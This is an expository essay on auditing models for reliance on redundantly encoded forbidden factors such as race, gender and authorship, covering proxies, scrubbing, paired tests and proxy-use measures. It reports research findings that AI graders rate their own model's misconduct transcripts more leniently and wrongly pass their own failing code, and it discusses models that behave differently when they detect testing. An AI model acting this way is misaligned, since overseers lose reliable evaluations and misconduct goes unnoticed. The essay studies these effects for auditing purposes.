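# Verifying that a model does not rely on a forbidden consideration that is redundantly encoded

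## What has to be shown, and why redundancy makes it hard

A *forbidden consideration* is a factor that a decision must not depend on. Anti-discrimination law in many countries forbids employers and lenders to consider an applicant's race. A shopping assistant built on a language model should not favour a product because the assistant's developer makes it. Researchers also learn little from a safety evaluation if the model behaves differently when its input reveals that it is being tested. In each case, an auditor has to show that the model's decisions do not rely on the forbidden consideration. This would be easy if the auditor could delete the information from one place and see what changed, but it is usually in several places at once, in other inputs and in different parts of the model's internal state, so deleting one copy proves very little.

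Suppose a firm removes the race field from every job application before a model scores it. The application still contains a college, a postcode and a first name, all of which correlate with race in the United States. If the firm also removes the name and postcode, the college remains. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested the effect of the college in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added one line to anonymised résumés, an active membership in a college's alumni tech network, and varied only the college. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and have broadly similar standing, signalled a white one. The prompt described a real company, Meta, and told the model not to discriminate. The open-source language models tested still recommended interviews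 significantly more often for candidates from the historically Black colleges.

Race was absent from the input and still seemed to affect the decision. The problem would be the same if the gap ran in the opposite direction, as readers may have expected. The cause may not be race, because, as Karvonen and Marks concede, a college also signals prestige, region and academic focus. Their best evidence that race was the cause is that the gap shrank when they neutralised a race-related signal inside the models. They had derived that signal from a separate dataset.

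A *proxy* for the forbidden consideration is a feature, or a combination of features, from which someone could predict it. Information has a *redundant encoding* when several inputs or several parts of a model carry it, so that removing one leaves the others. The term goes back at least to *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), whose appendix lists discrimination by redundant encoding as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring sex or race. The paper argues that group membership may be spread throughout months of a person's online activity, so deleting the profile fields that state it hides almost nothing. Its example is an informal study that used the stated preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men. Such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised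 Learning* (2016) later defined redundant encodings as ways of predicting protected attributes from other features, and credited a 2008 paper with the observation.

Those papers were about input data, but the same thing happens inside a model. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. The vector of activations for an input is that input's *representation*. To test whether a representation encodes a concept, researchers train a separate classifier, a *probe*, to predict the concept from the vector. Probes often succeed with demographic concepts because language models tend to encode these as directions in the space of activations. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract the average activation for one group from the average for the other. A successful probe shows that the representation contains the information, but not that the model uses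 it to make its decision.

### A model small enough to compute

A toy example lets us calculate the effect of redundancy exactly. Let A be the forbidden consideration, a binary factor equally likely to be 0 or 1. The decision-maker receives three features, X₁, X₂ and X₃, but not A itself. Each feature equals A with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent given A. The decision is the majority value of the three features. For example, the features could be college, postcode and name, and a decision of 1 could mean an interview.

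The majority matches A when all three copies are right or when exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

So anyone who knows the three features can guess A with 97.2% accuracy by taking their majority. The model never receives A, but it decides by the same majority, so it gives interviews to 97.2% of applicants with A = 1 and 2.8% of applicants with A = 0.

Deleting X₁ leaves two copies, which are both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01. In the other 18% of cases they disagree and the guesser has to toss a coin, so its overall accuracy is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Deleting X₂ as well leaves one copy, which is right 90% of the time by construction.

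| Copies left | Best accuracy in guessing A |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 50% |

Deleting the first feature lowers accuracy by 7.2 points, deleting the second doesn't change it, and deleting the third lowers it by 40. An auditor who deletes features one after another and stops when the effect levels off would stop just before the largest drop. Removing each feature on its own and adding up the losses also underestimates the effect, giving 21.6 points when the three features together raise accuracy 47.2 points above chance. Even the flat 90% understates how much information remains after the first deletion. The two remaining copies agree for 82% of people, and for those people the guess is right 98.8% of the time.

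Real proxies such as college and postcode share causes, so their errors are not independent. This lowers the accuracy that many copies can reach together, but it does not help the auditor. If the three copies always erred together, they would amount to one copy. Accuracy would be 90% from the start, and deleting any two copies would leave it there.

Something close to the toy model happens in real language models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated 100 neutral résumés for Singaporean job advertisements and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular ethnicity and gender. No variant had a name. They then had language models classify the candidate's gender and scored the answers by macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 3 Flash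 scored 0.472 with none of the added markers, about what guessing would give, and 0.474 with languages alone. Then adding activities raised the score to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861 and hobbies to 0.980. An employer who deleted only the hobbies would have lowered the score only to 0.861.

The ethnicity result shows that language is enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that redacting language is enough to hide it. The score stayed at about 0.97 or higher as long as the languages remained and dropped to 0.130 when they were removed, from which Tan and colleagues conclude that language dominates. That would make ethnicity a counter-example, a consideration with just one copy. But languages were always removed last, so the model was never tested on the other markers without them, such as mosque volunteering and a kompang ensemble (a Malay drum group). The toy model gives a reason to doubt that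 redacting language alone would be enough.

The amount of redundancy varies widely between datasets. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured it by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. Their score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. For gender, the AUC was 0.93 in Adult, a standard dataset on income, and above 0.99 in a collection of chest X-rays. For race in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, it was only 0.69. When the researchers flipped every favourable training label in the disadvantaged group to an unfavourable one, the gap between the groups' true positive rates rose from 0.08 to 0.55 for gender in Adult but did not significantly change in COMPAS. A model with strong proxies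 can learn to treat a group differently without receiving the group label, while weak proxies give it much less information about group membership.

### Four claims that are easily confused

Someone who reports that a model "does not rely on race" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it asserts | In the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | A is not among the inputs | True |
| Unrecoverable | Nobody can predict A from the inputs better than chance | False: 97.2% accuracy |
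| Unused | The decision draws neither on A nor on anything standing in for A | False: the decision is a vote among copies of A |
| No prohibited effect | A does not change the decision by any route that the rules forbid | Depends on the rules |

"Withheld" is the weakest of these conditions and the easiest for firms to document. The toy model satisfies it and fails the next two. A model can also receive a factor and ignore it, so "unused" can be true when "withheld" is false. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, made 80 versions of each résumé with different Indian first names, half associated with men and half with women, and found no overall difference in scores. This is modest evidence of non-use, since an average difference near zero can conceal differences in opposite directions, and the audit does point to possible differences for particular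 pairings of model and job. Still, together with the toy model, it is enough to show that either condition can hold without the other.

The strongest claim about information is that A is unrecoverable from the model's inputs. If the inputs reveal nothing about A, then A was not among them, and no computation on them can use information about A. This conclusion requires the claim to hold at full strength, which audits rarely test. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives an example that defeats feature-by-feature checking. Let X₁ be a fair coin, and let P be 1 exactly when X₁ and A differ. X₁ and P together determine A, although neither provides any information about it alone. Recoverability also depends on the method of prediction. If A is the product of two features, a model restricted to weighted sums will struggle to recover it, while a more flexible one will not. The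 choice of population matters too. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta, and asks which of these populations an auditor of a hiring tool should examine. A finding that a factor is unrecoverable is therefore always implicitly limited to particular features, a class of predictors and a population.

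Recoverability and use call for different evidence. The scores that Tan and colleagues report for guessing gender and ethnicity refute only the claim that these attributes are unrecoverable. To test for use, they had to look at decisions. In one comparison, the résumés differed only in the stated language, none of the jobs required a language, and the version associated with Chinese candidates won most often in all four models they tried. This bears on the claim that ethnicity is unused, because changing the stated language changed the outcome.

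The last two claims are also independent of each other. Tschantz describes a score that adds two features, P and X₁, in a population where P itself sets X₁ to minus P. Changing P while holding X₁ fixed changes the score, so the model uses P. But if X₁ responds as it would in reality, the score stays at zero. Some researchers think this cancellation absolves the model, but an applicant whom the model would treat differently if X₁ stopped offsetting P might disagree.

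The reverse case is more common. A model might use income because it predicts repayment, not because it reveals race, even though past discrimination has lowered the incomes of one racial group. On a narrow reading of "use", the model does not use race. Race still affects the decision through income, and whether that is permitted depends on the rules.

Even when A is unrecoverable, it can still have a causal effect on the decision. Suppose the model's only input is A, flipped or left alone by a hidden fair coin toss. The input is statistically unrelated to A, so nobody can recover A from it. But for each individual, if the coin had landed the same way, a different value of A would have produced the opposite decision. Tschantz uses a similar example to distinguish fairness to groups, which this model satisfies, from fairness to individuals, which it arguably violates. This case is unlikely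 to arise in a hiring system, but it shows that testing whether A can be recovered is different from testing whether A has a causal effect.

### What exactly is forbidden

None of these claims has a definite meaning until the auditor decides what the rule covers. It might cover only the attribute itself, anything that stands in for the attribute, or only those stand-ins that lack an independent justification.

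If only A itself is off limits, the toy model passes, and so would almost any system whose designers deleted the column for A. If every stand-in for A is off limits, the model fails. It also fails if justification matters, because its three features contain only A and noise. But if X₁ also carried a real signal of skill, as a college might, the auditor would have to separate X₁'s influence through skill from its influence through A and judge each on its own.

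Tschantz surveyed how researchers and lawyers define "proxy" and found that the definitions involve three kinds of relation. In a statistical relation, the feature is associated with the protected attribute, and Tschantz calls this association "capacity". In a causal relation, the feature affects the output. In an intentional relation, someone chose the feature in order to reach the protected group. Definitions combine these in various ways, and one influential definition of "proxy use" requires both a strong association and an influence on the decision.

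The reason for combining them is that capacity alone makes far too many features count as proxies. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The allele is associated with race, so on the purely statistical notion the test is a proxy for race even when a clinic uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia, which seems absurd. Almost any two interesting variables are at least weakly associated, so an auditor who relies only on correlations can find one to implicate nearly every feature. Tschantz doubts that "proxy discrimination" can serve as a category for banning features or models, because a precise definition would either be artificially narrow or disallow almost all classification. On this view, the term is still useful as a name for a cluster of concerns, and a case becomes more serious as more of the relations hold and as they hold more strongly.

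In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2025) starts from much the same disagreement but reaches a different conclusion. She sorts existing accounts into statistical, historical and intentional ones and finds a counter-example to each.

The statistical account she discusses comes from Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz. They count a trait as a proxy when it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait, so controlling for the protected trait removes its predictive power. This works well for an insurer that may not use genetic information but does use membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. But it works badly for a lender that uses postcodes, because postcodes also track wealth and would still predict repayment after one controlled for race. The account therefore doesn't count them as a proxy for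 race.

On historical accounts, such as Gabbrielle Johnson's, a trait is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. The postcode therefore counts as a proxy, but the Facebook group does not. Johnson's version does not require a present correlation, so some proxies would be undetectable by any statistical test. The intentional account comes from American constitutional law, particularly *Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court case about a hiring preference for veterans at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women. Since nobody usually instructs a learning algorithm to seek out a protected group, almost nothing in machine learning counts as a proxy on this account.

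Redundancy creates a further difficulty for the statistical account. The natural test is to fit the model with and without the protected trait and see whether the suspected proxy loses weight when the trait is included, but this test is least reliable when the copies are best. Tschantz considers two features that are equally good predictors. Ridge regression, a common fitting method that spreads weight across correlated inputs, gives each feature a weight of 0.5 when it has both, and gives either one a weight of 1 when it has only that one. An auditor who starts from the first feature will conclude that it is a proxy for the second, and an auditor who starts from the second will conclude the reverse. Under lasso regression, which tends to drop features altogether, the weights are unstable and either feature may end up with zero.

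Hellman distinguishes a descriptive from a normative sense of "proxy". All three accounts describe relations that people call proxy relations, and she sees no way to choose among them as descriptions. But people want to know whether using a given trait should be treated as if it were using the protected one, which is a normative question. She argues that the answer depends on what discrimination is and on why the protected trait is protected. If discriminating means taking the protected trait as one's own reason for acting, only deliberate proxies count, but if it is enough that the protected trait causes the different treatment, all three accounts remain candidates.

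She favours the causal view, and holds that traits such as race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds tends to express denigration. So a system that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a normative proxy for sex, because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Postcodes in lending are a closer case, but the well-known history of redlining, the refusal of credit to Black neighbourhoods, makes it plausible that they are a normative proxy for race. She thinks a university's preference for applicants whose parents did not attend college is not a normative proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to increase racial diversity.

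Hellman argues persuasively that no measurement of a model can settle what the rule covers, but her own criterion is harder to apply when the forbidden consideration is redundantly encoded. A weighted sum of two hundred browsing signals may predict sex as well as attendance at Wellesley does, but unlike Wellesley, it has no social meaning that anyone would recognise. If expression is what matters, it is difficult to see how such a sum could count as a proxy, and an auditor may reasonably find that conclusion unacceptable.

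Her more general point, that the meaning of "proxy" depends on the purpose of the prohibition, applies better here. Signs of testing are off limits because, if a model responds to them, its behaviour in the test doesn't represent its later behaviour. Any cue with this effect defeats the purpose of the prohibition, regardless of what it expresses or how innocently it got into the prompt.

The law had not settled these questions at the time of the accounts below. In the United States, Hellman wrote in October 2025, treating people differently on a protected ground carried a heavy burden of justification, while a neutral criterion with a disparate impact carried a much lighter one. In a July 2025 memorandum, the Justice Department told recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria that function as proxies violate federal law if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage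 people on protected grounds. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, written after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-based university admissions, Fagan found no clear legal test for proxy variables and proposed comparing models and favoring the one with less proxy power when two predict equally well. Outside the United States, the usual terms are direct and indirect discrimination, and Hellman notes that the line between them is less sharp than the American one. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2018 study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius named non-discrimination law and data protection law as the main safeguards in Europe, and warned that most non-discrimination statutes do not cover groups that an AI system invents and that correlate with no protected characteristic. The EU's AI Act later required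 providers of high-risk systems to look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues observed in 2025 that it left completely undefined how they should do so.

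## Removing or changing the input

The simplest way to keep a forbidden consideration out of a decision is to withhold it from the model. An auditor can check whether this worked with *input removal*, a test that measures how much information about the factor remains. The auditor first deletes the field that states the factor, then its explicit signals, which for gender would include first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". Next, the auditor trains a classifier to predict the factor from whatever remains and tests it on people who were not in the training data. Finally, the auditor reports the classifier's accuracy beside the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group. If 80% of the applicants are men, a classifier that gets gender right 80% of the time does no better than always guessing "man".

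If the classifier's accuracy at predicting the forbidden factor falls to the base rate, a decision model no more capable than the classifier could not have inferred the factor from its inputs in that population. If accuracy stays high, the decision model could be relying on the factor, but it may not be.

### What scrubbing leaves behind

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) used 397,340 online biographies to train models to predict a person's occupation, out of 28, from the biography without its first sentence. The researchers deleted the person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mr". They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations so that knowing the occupation would not improve on 50% accuracy. A classifier that used only which words were present was 65.5%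 accurate, and a neural network was 68.2% accurate. So many words correlated with gender that the researchers thought it infeasible to delete them all.

Scrubbing narrowed the gaps between men and women in how often the models recognised their occupations, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But the remaining gaps still followed the existing gender balance of each occupation, and in the simplest model the correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. The neural network trained on scrubbed text also gave more weight to the word "women" than the one trained on full text, which suggests that it used the word as a substitute for the deleted indicators of gender. When the researchers put "she" back into the test biographies, the scrubbed network attended to it heavily, although the word had never appeared in its training data for this task. The network had started from word vectors pretrained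 on ordinary web text, where "she" is common. Scrubbing the training data therefore does not make a model insensitive to a signal that appears in later inputs.

How much an auditor finds depends heavily on the classifier. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched men and women on experience, degree, field and skills, then removed more and more of the text. They measured how well gender could be predicted using AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

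| Removed from the résumé | Classifier | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weighted word counts | 0.85 |
| Names and other identifiers | Weighted word counts | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Weighted word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Weighted word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a neural language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most predictive features | BigBird | 0.78 |
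| Also the 10,000 most predictive | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most predictive | BigBird | 0.54 |

Removing hobbies left the word-count classifier's score at 0.75. A better classifier, given the same text, scored higher than the word-count classifier had when the gendered words and hobbies were still included. The 0.75 therefore reflected the limits of word counting, and an auditor who stopped there could easily have mistaken the unchanged score for a sign that little was left to remove.

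Parasurama and Sedoc trained BigBird before they deleted the predictive features and did not retrain it afterwards, so the lowest gender AUC, 0.54, is also at best a lower bound on what someone could recover. A classifier trained afresh on the edited résumés could have learned to use the remaining words. The deletions also eventually made the résumés less useful for judging applicants. A second model, which predicted whether the applicant got a callback, performed as well as before until the gender AUC was down to about 0.7, and got worse after that.

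A language model that rewrites an application can add signals that the applicant never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymised job-matching profiles with 40 names and had several models write German résumés from them. The profiles contained no information about gender, so any trace of it in the résumés came from the name. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles, but a simple classifier still identified the gender of the name with 82.5% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, against a base rate of 50%. One of the main clues was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. The scrubbing had merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, the male and female forms, into a single token, but the choice between that token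 and *Fachkraft* still indicated gender.

For ethnicity, the same classifiers scored close to 50%, yet some of the résumés written for Turkish names listed Turkish as the applicant's mother tongue. The average score can therefore be near the base rate even when a few people's group is obvious to any reader.

Automatic redaction tools have a similar weakness, as Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *RAT-Bench*. They ran 12 tools on synthetic texts about people with realistic American demographics, then had GPT-4.1 infer personal details from the redacted versions. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough traits to narrow the field to fewer than about five people. After redaction, the model re-identified the person in 44% of texts that stated the details plainly and 69% of those that put them in unusual forms.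 Where the text only implied the details, redaction lowered the rate from 32% to 28%. For plainly stated details, one method that repeatedly rewrites the text in response to a simulated attacker lowered the rate to 2% when given all 15 attributes to hide, but the rate was 44% when it was given only five.

These percentages don't carry over to hiring, because identifying a person is a different task from guessing their race or gender. But an auditor of a hiring model also depends on a list, and can redact only the signals that somebody has thought of. Krčo and colleagues also found that GPT-5 often refused to guess personal attributes. An auditor who uses a language model as the classifier has to count refusals separately, or they will make it seem that the input doesn't reveal the attribute.

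Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether models could infer ethnicity from résumés without language cues. The Singaporean résumé study by Tan and colleagues had not tested this because it always removed languages last. All 620 of Chen and Xiao's résumés, written for jobs in Sydney, had an identical line declaring professional English, and only the prose about community work, activities and interests varied. Language models choosing among five ethnocultural groups, with the option of "cannot determine", named the intended group 75.7% of the time. Every model was always right with the most explicit cues, but accuracy with the faintest cues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. Redacting the languages would not have hidden ethnicity, and an audit that used only obvious cues would have missed how much the models differ.

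### Recoverable but perhaps unused

Chen and Xiao then asked the models to score the same résumés against job descriptions. Any effect common to the minority versions was under 0.13 points out of 100 relative to the Anglo versions. The models could usually identify the group when asked, but the group made almost no difference to their scores. Their shortlisting decisions were less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

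Tan and colleagues did find that outcomes differed by group across 18 models, so the Australian result may not hold for other models, markers or countries. The choice of measure may also explain part of the difference between the studies. Tan and colleagues counted how often each version of a résumé reached the top score for its job, which can depend on a single point. A bias too small to notice in average scores could still determine who gets an interview. Chen and Xiao calculated the same measure, but their margins of error were too wide to support a firm conclusion, and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

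High residual accuracy is therefore a reason to examine the decisions, but a poor basis for a finding of discrimination. Leininger and colleagues likewise describe leakage as a prerequisite for downstream bias, not as evidence of it.

### Paired tests and the problem of spare copies

In a *paired test*, the auditor runs the model on two inputs that differ only in the forbidden consideration, or in a signal of it, and compares the outputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran this test on biographies, removing first names and swapping "he" for "she", "Mr" for "Ms" and so on. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of people in the simplest model, 12.2% in one based on averaged word vectors, and 4.6% in the neural network. Since nothing else differed, these changes are good evidence that the models responded to the swapped words.

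The test is much weaker when the output stays the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues cautioned that their test showed only what the classifier would predict if the same biography used the other gender's words. A person of the other gender might have a different biography altogether, so the test did not show what the classifier would predict if the person's gender were different.

The toy model from the previous section, a majority vote among three copies of A that are each 90% accurate, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an auditor flips X₁ and leaves the other two alone. If X₂ and X₃ agree, they outvote X₁ whatever its value, so the decision can change only when they disagree. That happens when exactly one of them is wrong:

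2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If the auditor flips two copies, the decision changes whenever those two originally agreed, which is 82% of the time. Flipping all three reverses every decision.

| Copies flipped | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| One | 18% |
| Two | 82% |
| All three | 100% |

Changing only the college would leave 82% of decisions the same. As with deletion, testing each copy separately and adding up the results gives only 54%, well short of the full effect. More redundancy makes the problem worse. With five copies of the same quality, the majority matches A for 99.1% of people, but flipping one copy changes only 4.9% of decisions. If the copies were perfect, flipping one would never change a decision. Tests that change one signal therefore understate a model's reliance most when the model has the best information about the factor.

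Philosophers of causation call this kind of case overdetermination. If two assassins fire at once and either bullet alone would have killed the victim, a test that removes one shot at a time shows no effect from either. David Lewis's 1973 paper *Causation* built a theory on what would have happened without the cause, but set symmetrical cases like this aside. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposed a measure that handles them. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event decisive.

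In the toy model, all three copies agree for 73% of applicants. For these applicants, flipping any one copy doesn't change the decision, but it would if one other copy were different, so each copy has a responsibility of one half. A paired test on a single copy would show no effect for any of them.

This suggests two better tests. The first changes all the known signals together. The auditor can check whether the list of signals was complete by running the gender or race classifier on the edited input. In the toy model, after the auditor flips X₁ alone, a classifier that takes the majority of the features still predicts the applicant's original group 82.8% of the time, so the edit has clearly missed other signals. After all three flips, it does so only 2.8% of the time. The second test changes one signal while the rest are absent or in conflict, so that the one signal could decide the outcome.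 Adding a college to an otherwise anonymous résumé does roughly this. Neither test helps with a copy of the forbidden information that the auditor doesn't know about and the classifier can't detect.

Paired tests can also exaggerate a model's reliance on the forbidden consideration. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, ethnically marked candidates appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate of an Anglo comparator. The models also strongly tended to pick the first résumé. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of pairs a tie, and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao treat the disparity as an artefact of the forced choice. That seems right for a system that scores applicants independently. But an employer with one vacancy also has to choose, and if a model consistently breaks ties against one group, that group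 loses jobs. The auditor should give the model the same options it will have in use and run each pair in both orders.

### Changing the label on a model's own work

When a language model grades other models' work, authorship is a forbidden consideration, because a grader that favours models like itself could overlook their misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, includes a paired test for this bias. Anthropic had noticed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to rate transcripts more favourably when told that another instance of Claude had produced them. It gave Mythos 5.1 transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions, and attributed each one to Claude in one condition and to another frontier model in the other. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1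 points on a ten-point scale when transcripts were attributed to Claude. The effect is small, but Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show it clearly.

The test is well designed to isolate the effect of the label, but the label is only one copy of the information about who wrote a transcript. Phrasing, formatting and habits of reasoning may also reveal the author, and these are identical in both conditions. If a grader recognised Claude's style and added half a point whatever the label, both scores would rise by half a point and the difference between them would still be 0.1. A grader that recognised the style might also discount a false label, which would make the measured effect smaller.

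To detect favouritism of that sort, an auditor has to compare work by different authors, which may differ in quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this criticism of early studies of self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers as those of unrelated models. On a benchmark of simple instructions, 11 of 12 judges also favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

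These judges saw no labels showing which answers were theirs, so a relabelling test would have missed the whole effect. However, the judges may not have been responding to authorship. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may well misunderstand it again when grading, and so pass its own errors without recognising them as its own. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own outputs, which is some evidence for recognition, but shared misunderstandings could still account for part of the gap.

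Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found the opposite pattern in a task with no style to recognise. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. With no labels, the judges showed practically no overall preference for their own selections (0.003 points) after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. But the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" moved the scores apart by about 0.4 points, regardless of which model had made the selection.

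In one study the judges favoured their own work even without a label, and in the other they followed the label rather than the work. A grader could pass either test and fail the other. The 0.1-point figure for Mythos 5.1 estimates the effect of the label and does not bound the effect of style.

### Averaging the factor out

Developers who control a model's training can include the forbidden factor during training and neutralise it when the model makes predictions, rather than deleting it. This can remove proxy effects that deletion leaves in place. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed the method in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, and Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) developed the same idea for insurers in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*.

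Write x for a person's permitted features, a for a value of the forbidden factor, and μ(x, a) for the best prediction given both. A model trained without the factor learns

μ(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) · P(a | x)

This is an average of the full predictions, weighted by how likely each value of the factor is for someone with features x. In effect the blind model guesses the person's group from x and adjusts its prediction accordingly. The alternative uses the same weights for everybody:

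h(x) = Σₐ μ(x, a) · P(a)

Suppose past employers hired 60% of applicants with A = 1 and 20% of those with A = 0, and ignored college. The two groups are equally large, and one college attribute, X, matches A for 90% of applicants. A model trained without A predicts a hiring rate of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% for applicants with X = 1, and 24% for those with X = 0. The model gives college a 32-point effect, although college had no effect on hiring, because it is the best available substitute for A. A model trained on both A and X can attribute the difference to A and give college no weight. Averaging its predictions over A then produces the same prediction, 40%, for everyone.

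The method keeps the permitted feature's own contribution. If the college also raised an applicant's chances by 10 points within each group, the blind model would show a gap of 42 points between X = 1 and X = 0, and the averaged model would show a gap of 10. An auditor can also measure proxy effects by comparing the two models, since the difference between μ(x) and h(x) for a given applicant is the part of the blind prediction that comes from using x as a proxy for group.

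All this depends on separating the effect of A from the effects of its copies, which is hardest when the copies closely match A. In the three-feature toy model, only about one in 730 applicants whose features all equal 1 has A = 0, so the estimate of μ for that combination would rest on very few people, or on the model's extrapolation from others. The fitting method matters too. Ridge regression, as in the example from Tschantz, divides the weight equally between a factor and its exact duplicate, so averaging out the factor would leave half of the effect in the duplicate.

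Averaging also does not correct a bias against the proxy itself. If past employers marked down every graduate of a women's college because of the college, the full model would correctly learn that the college lowers the chance of being hired, and would keep that penalty after averaging over gender. The developer also needs to know each person's value of A in the training data, which many firms do not collect. The method has no straightforward equivalent for an employer who buys access to a general-purpose language model, because the model's training text has no column for race to include and then average over.

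## Searching the model for parts that act as proxies

An auditor who can read the model, and not just change its inputs, can look for steps in its calculation that reconstruct the forbidden consideration from other inputs and then affect the decision. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines this as *proxy use* and gives an algorithm for finding it. A model has proxy use of a factor if one of its intermediate computations is strongly associated with the factor and influences the output.

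Datta and colleagues' main example is the American department store Target, which predicted from shopping histories which customers were pregnant and used the predictions to market baby products. Suppose a retailer advertises to everyone who buys both prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion. The retailer never asks about pregnancy, but "bought both" stands in for it. If the retailer instead advertises to people who buy prenatal vitamins and camping gear, the purchase history still reveals who is pregnant, but the rule doesn't extract that information. Datta and colleagues wanted a test that fails the first rule and passes the second.

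### Association and influence

Take any expression S inside the program that computes the model's decision. S could be a single input, a comparison such as "age under 31", a branch of a decision tree or the whole program. The association between S and the forbidden consideration A is

association(S, A) = 1 − [H(S | A) + H(A | S)] / H(S, A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about S that remains for someone who knows A. The association is 0 if S and A are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

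To measure influence, the auditor cuts S out of the program and calls what is left "rest". For a random person x, the auditor replaces the value of S with its value for another random person, x′, and leaves everything else alone. The influence is how often the decision changes:

influence(S) = Pr[ rest(x, S(x)) ≠ rest(x, S(x′)) ]

The model has (ε, δ)-proxy use of A if some S has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ.

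The influence condition keeps a model from failing for computing something that never affects its decisions. The association condition is needed too, because otherwise every part of the model that affects its decisions would count as a proxy. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), which starts from discrimination law, also requires both conditions.

The association formula includes uncertainty in both directions because a one-way measure would count the full set of inputs as a proxy in almost any model. With enough inputs, someone can predict nearly any personal characteristic. Suppose the last digit of a postcode reveals race and the other digits don't. The whole postcode predicts race perfectly, but race does not predict the whole postcode, so the two-way formula scores the postcode lower than its last digit.

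In the toy model, which decides by a majority vote among three 90%-accurate copies of A, these formulas give the following values.

| Part of the model | Information about A | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.53 bits | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Sum of two copies | 0.74 bits | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Majority of three | 0.82 bits | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Random replacement alters a single copy half the time, and the altered copy changes the decision only when the other two disagree, which happens for 18% of applicants. Each copy's influence is therefore 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. With both thresholds at 0.1, an auditor who scored each input separately would find no proxy. The sum of two copies and the majority both clearly exceed the thresholds.

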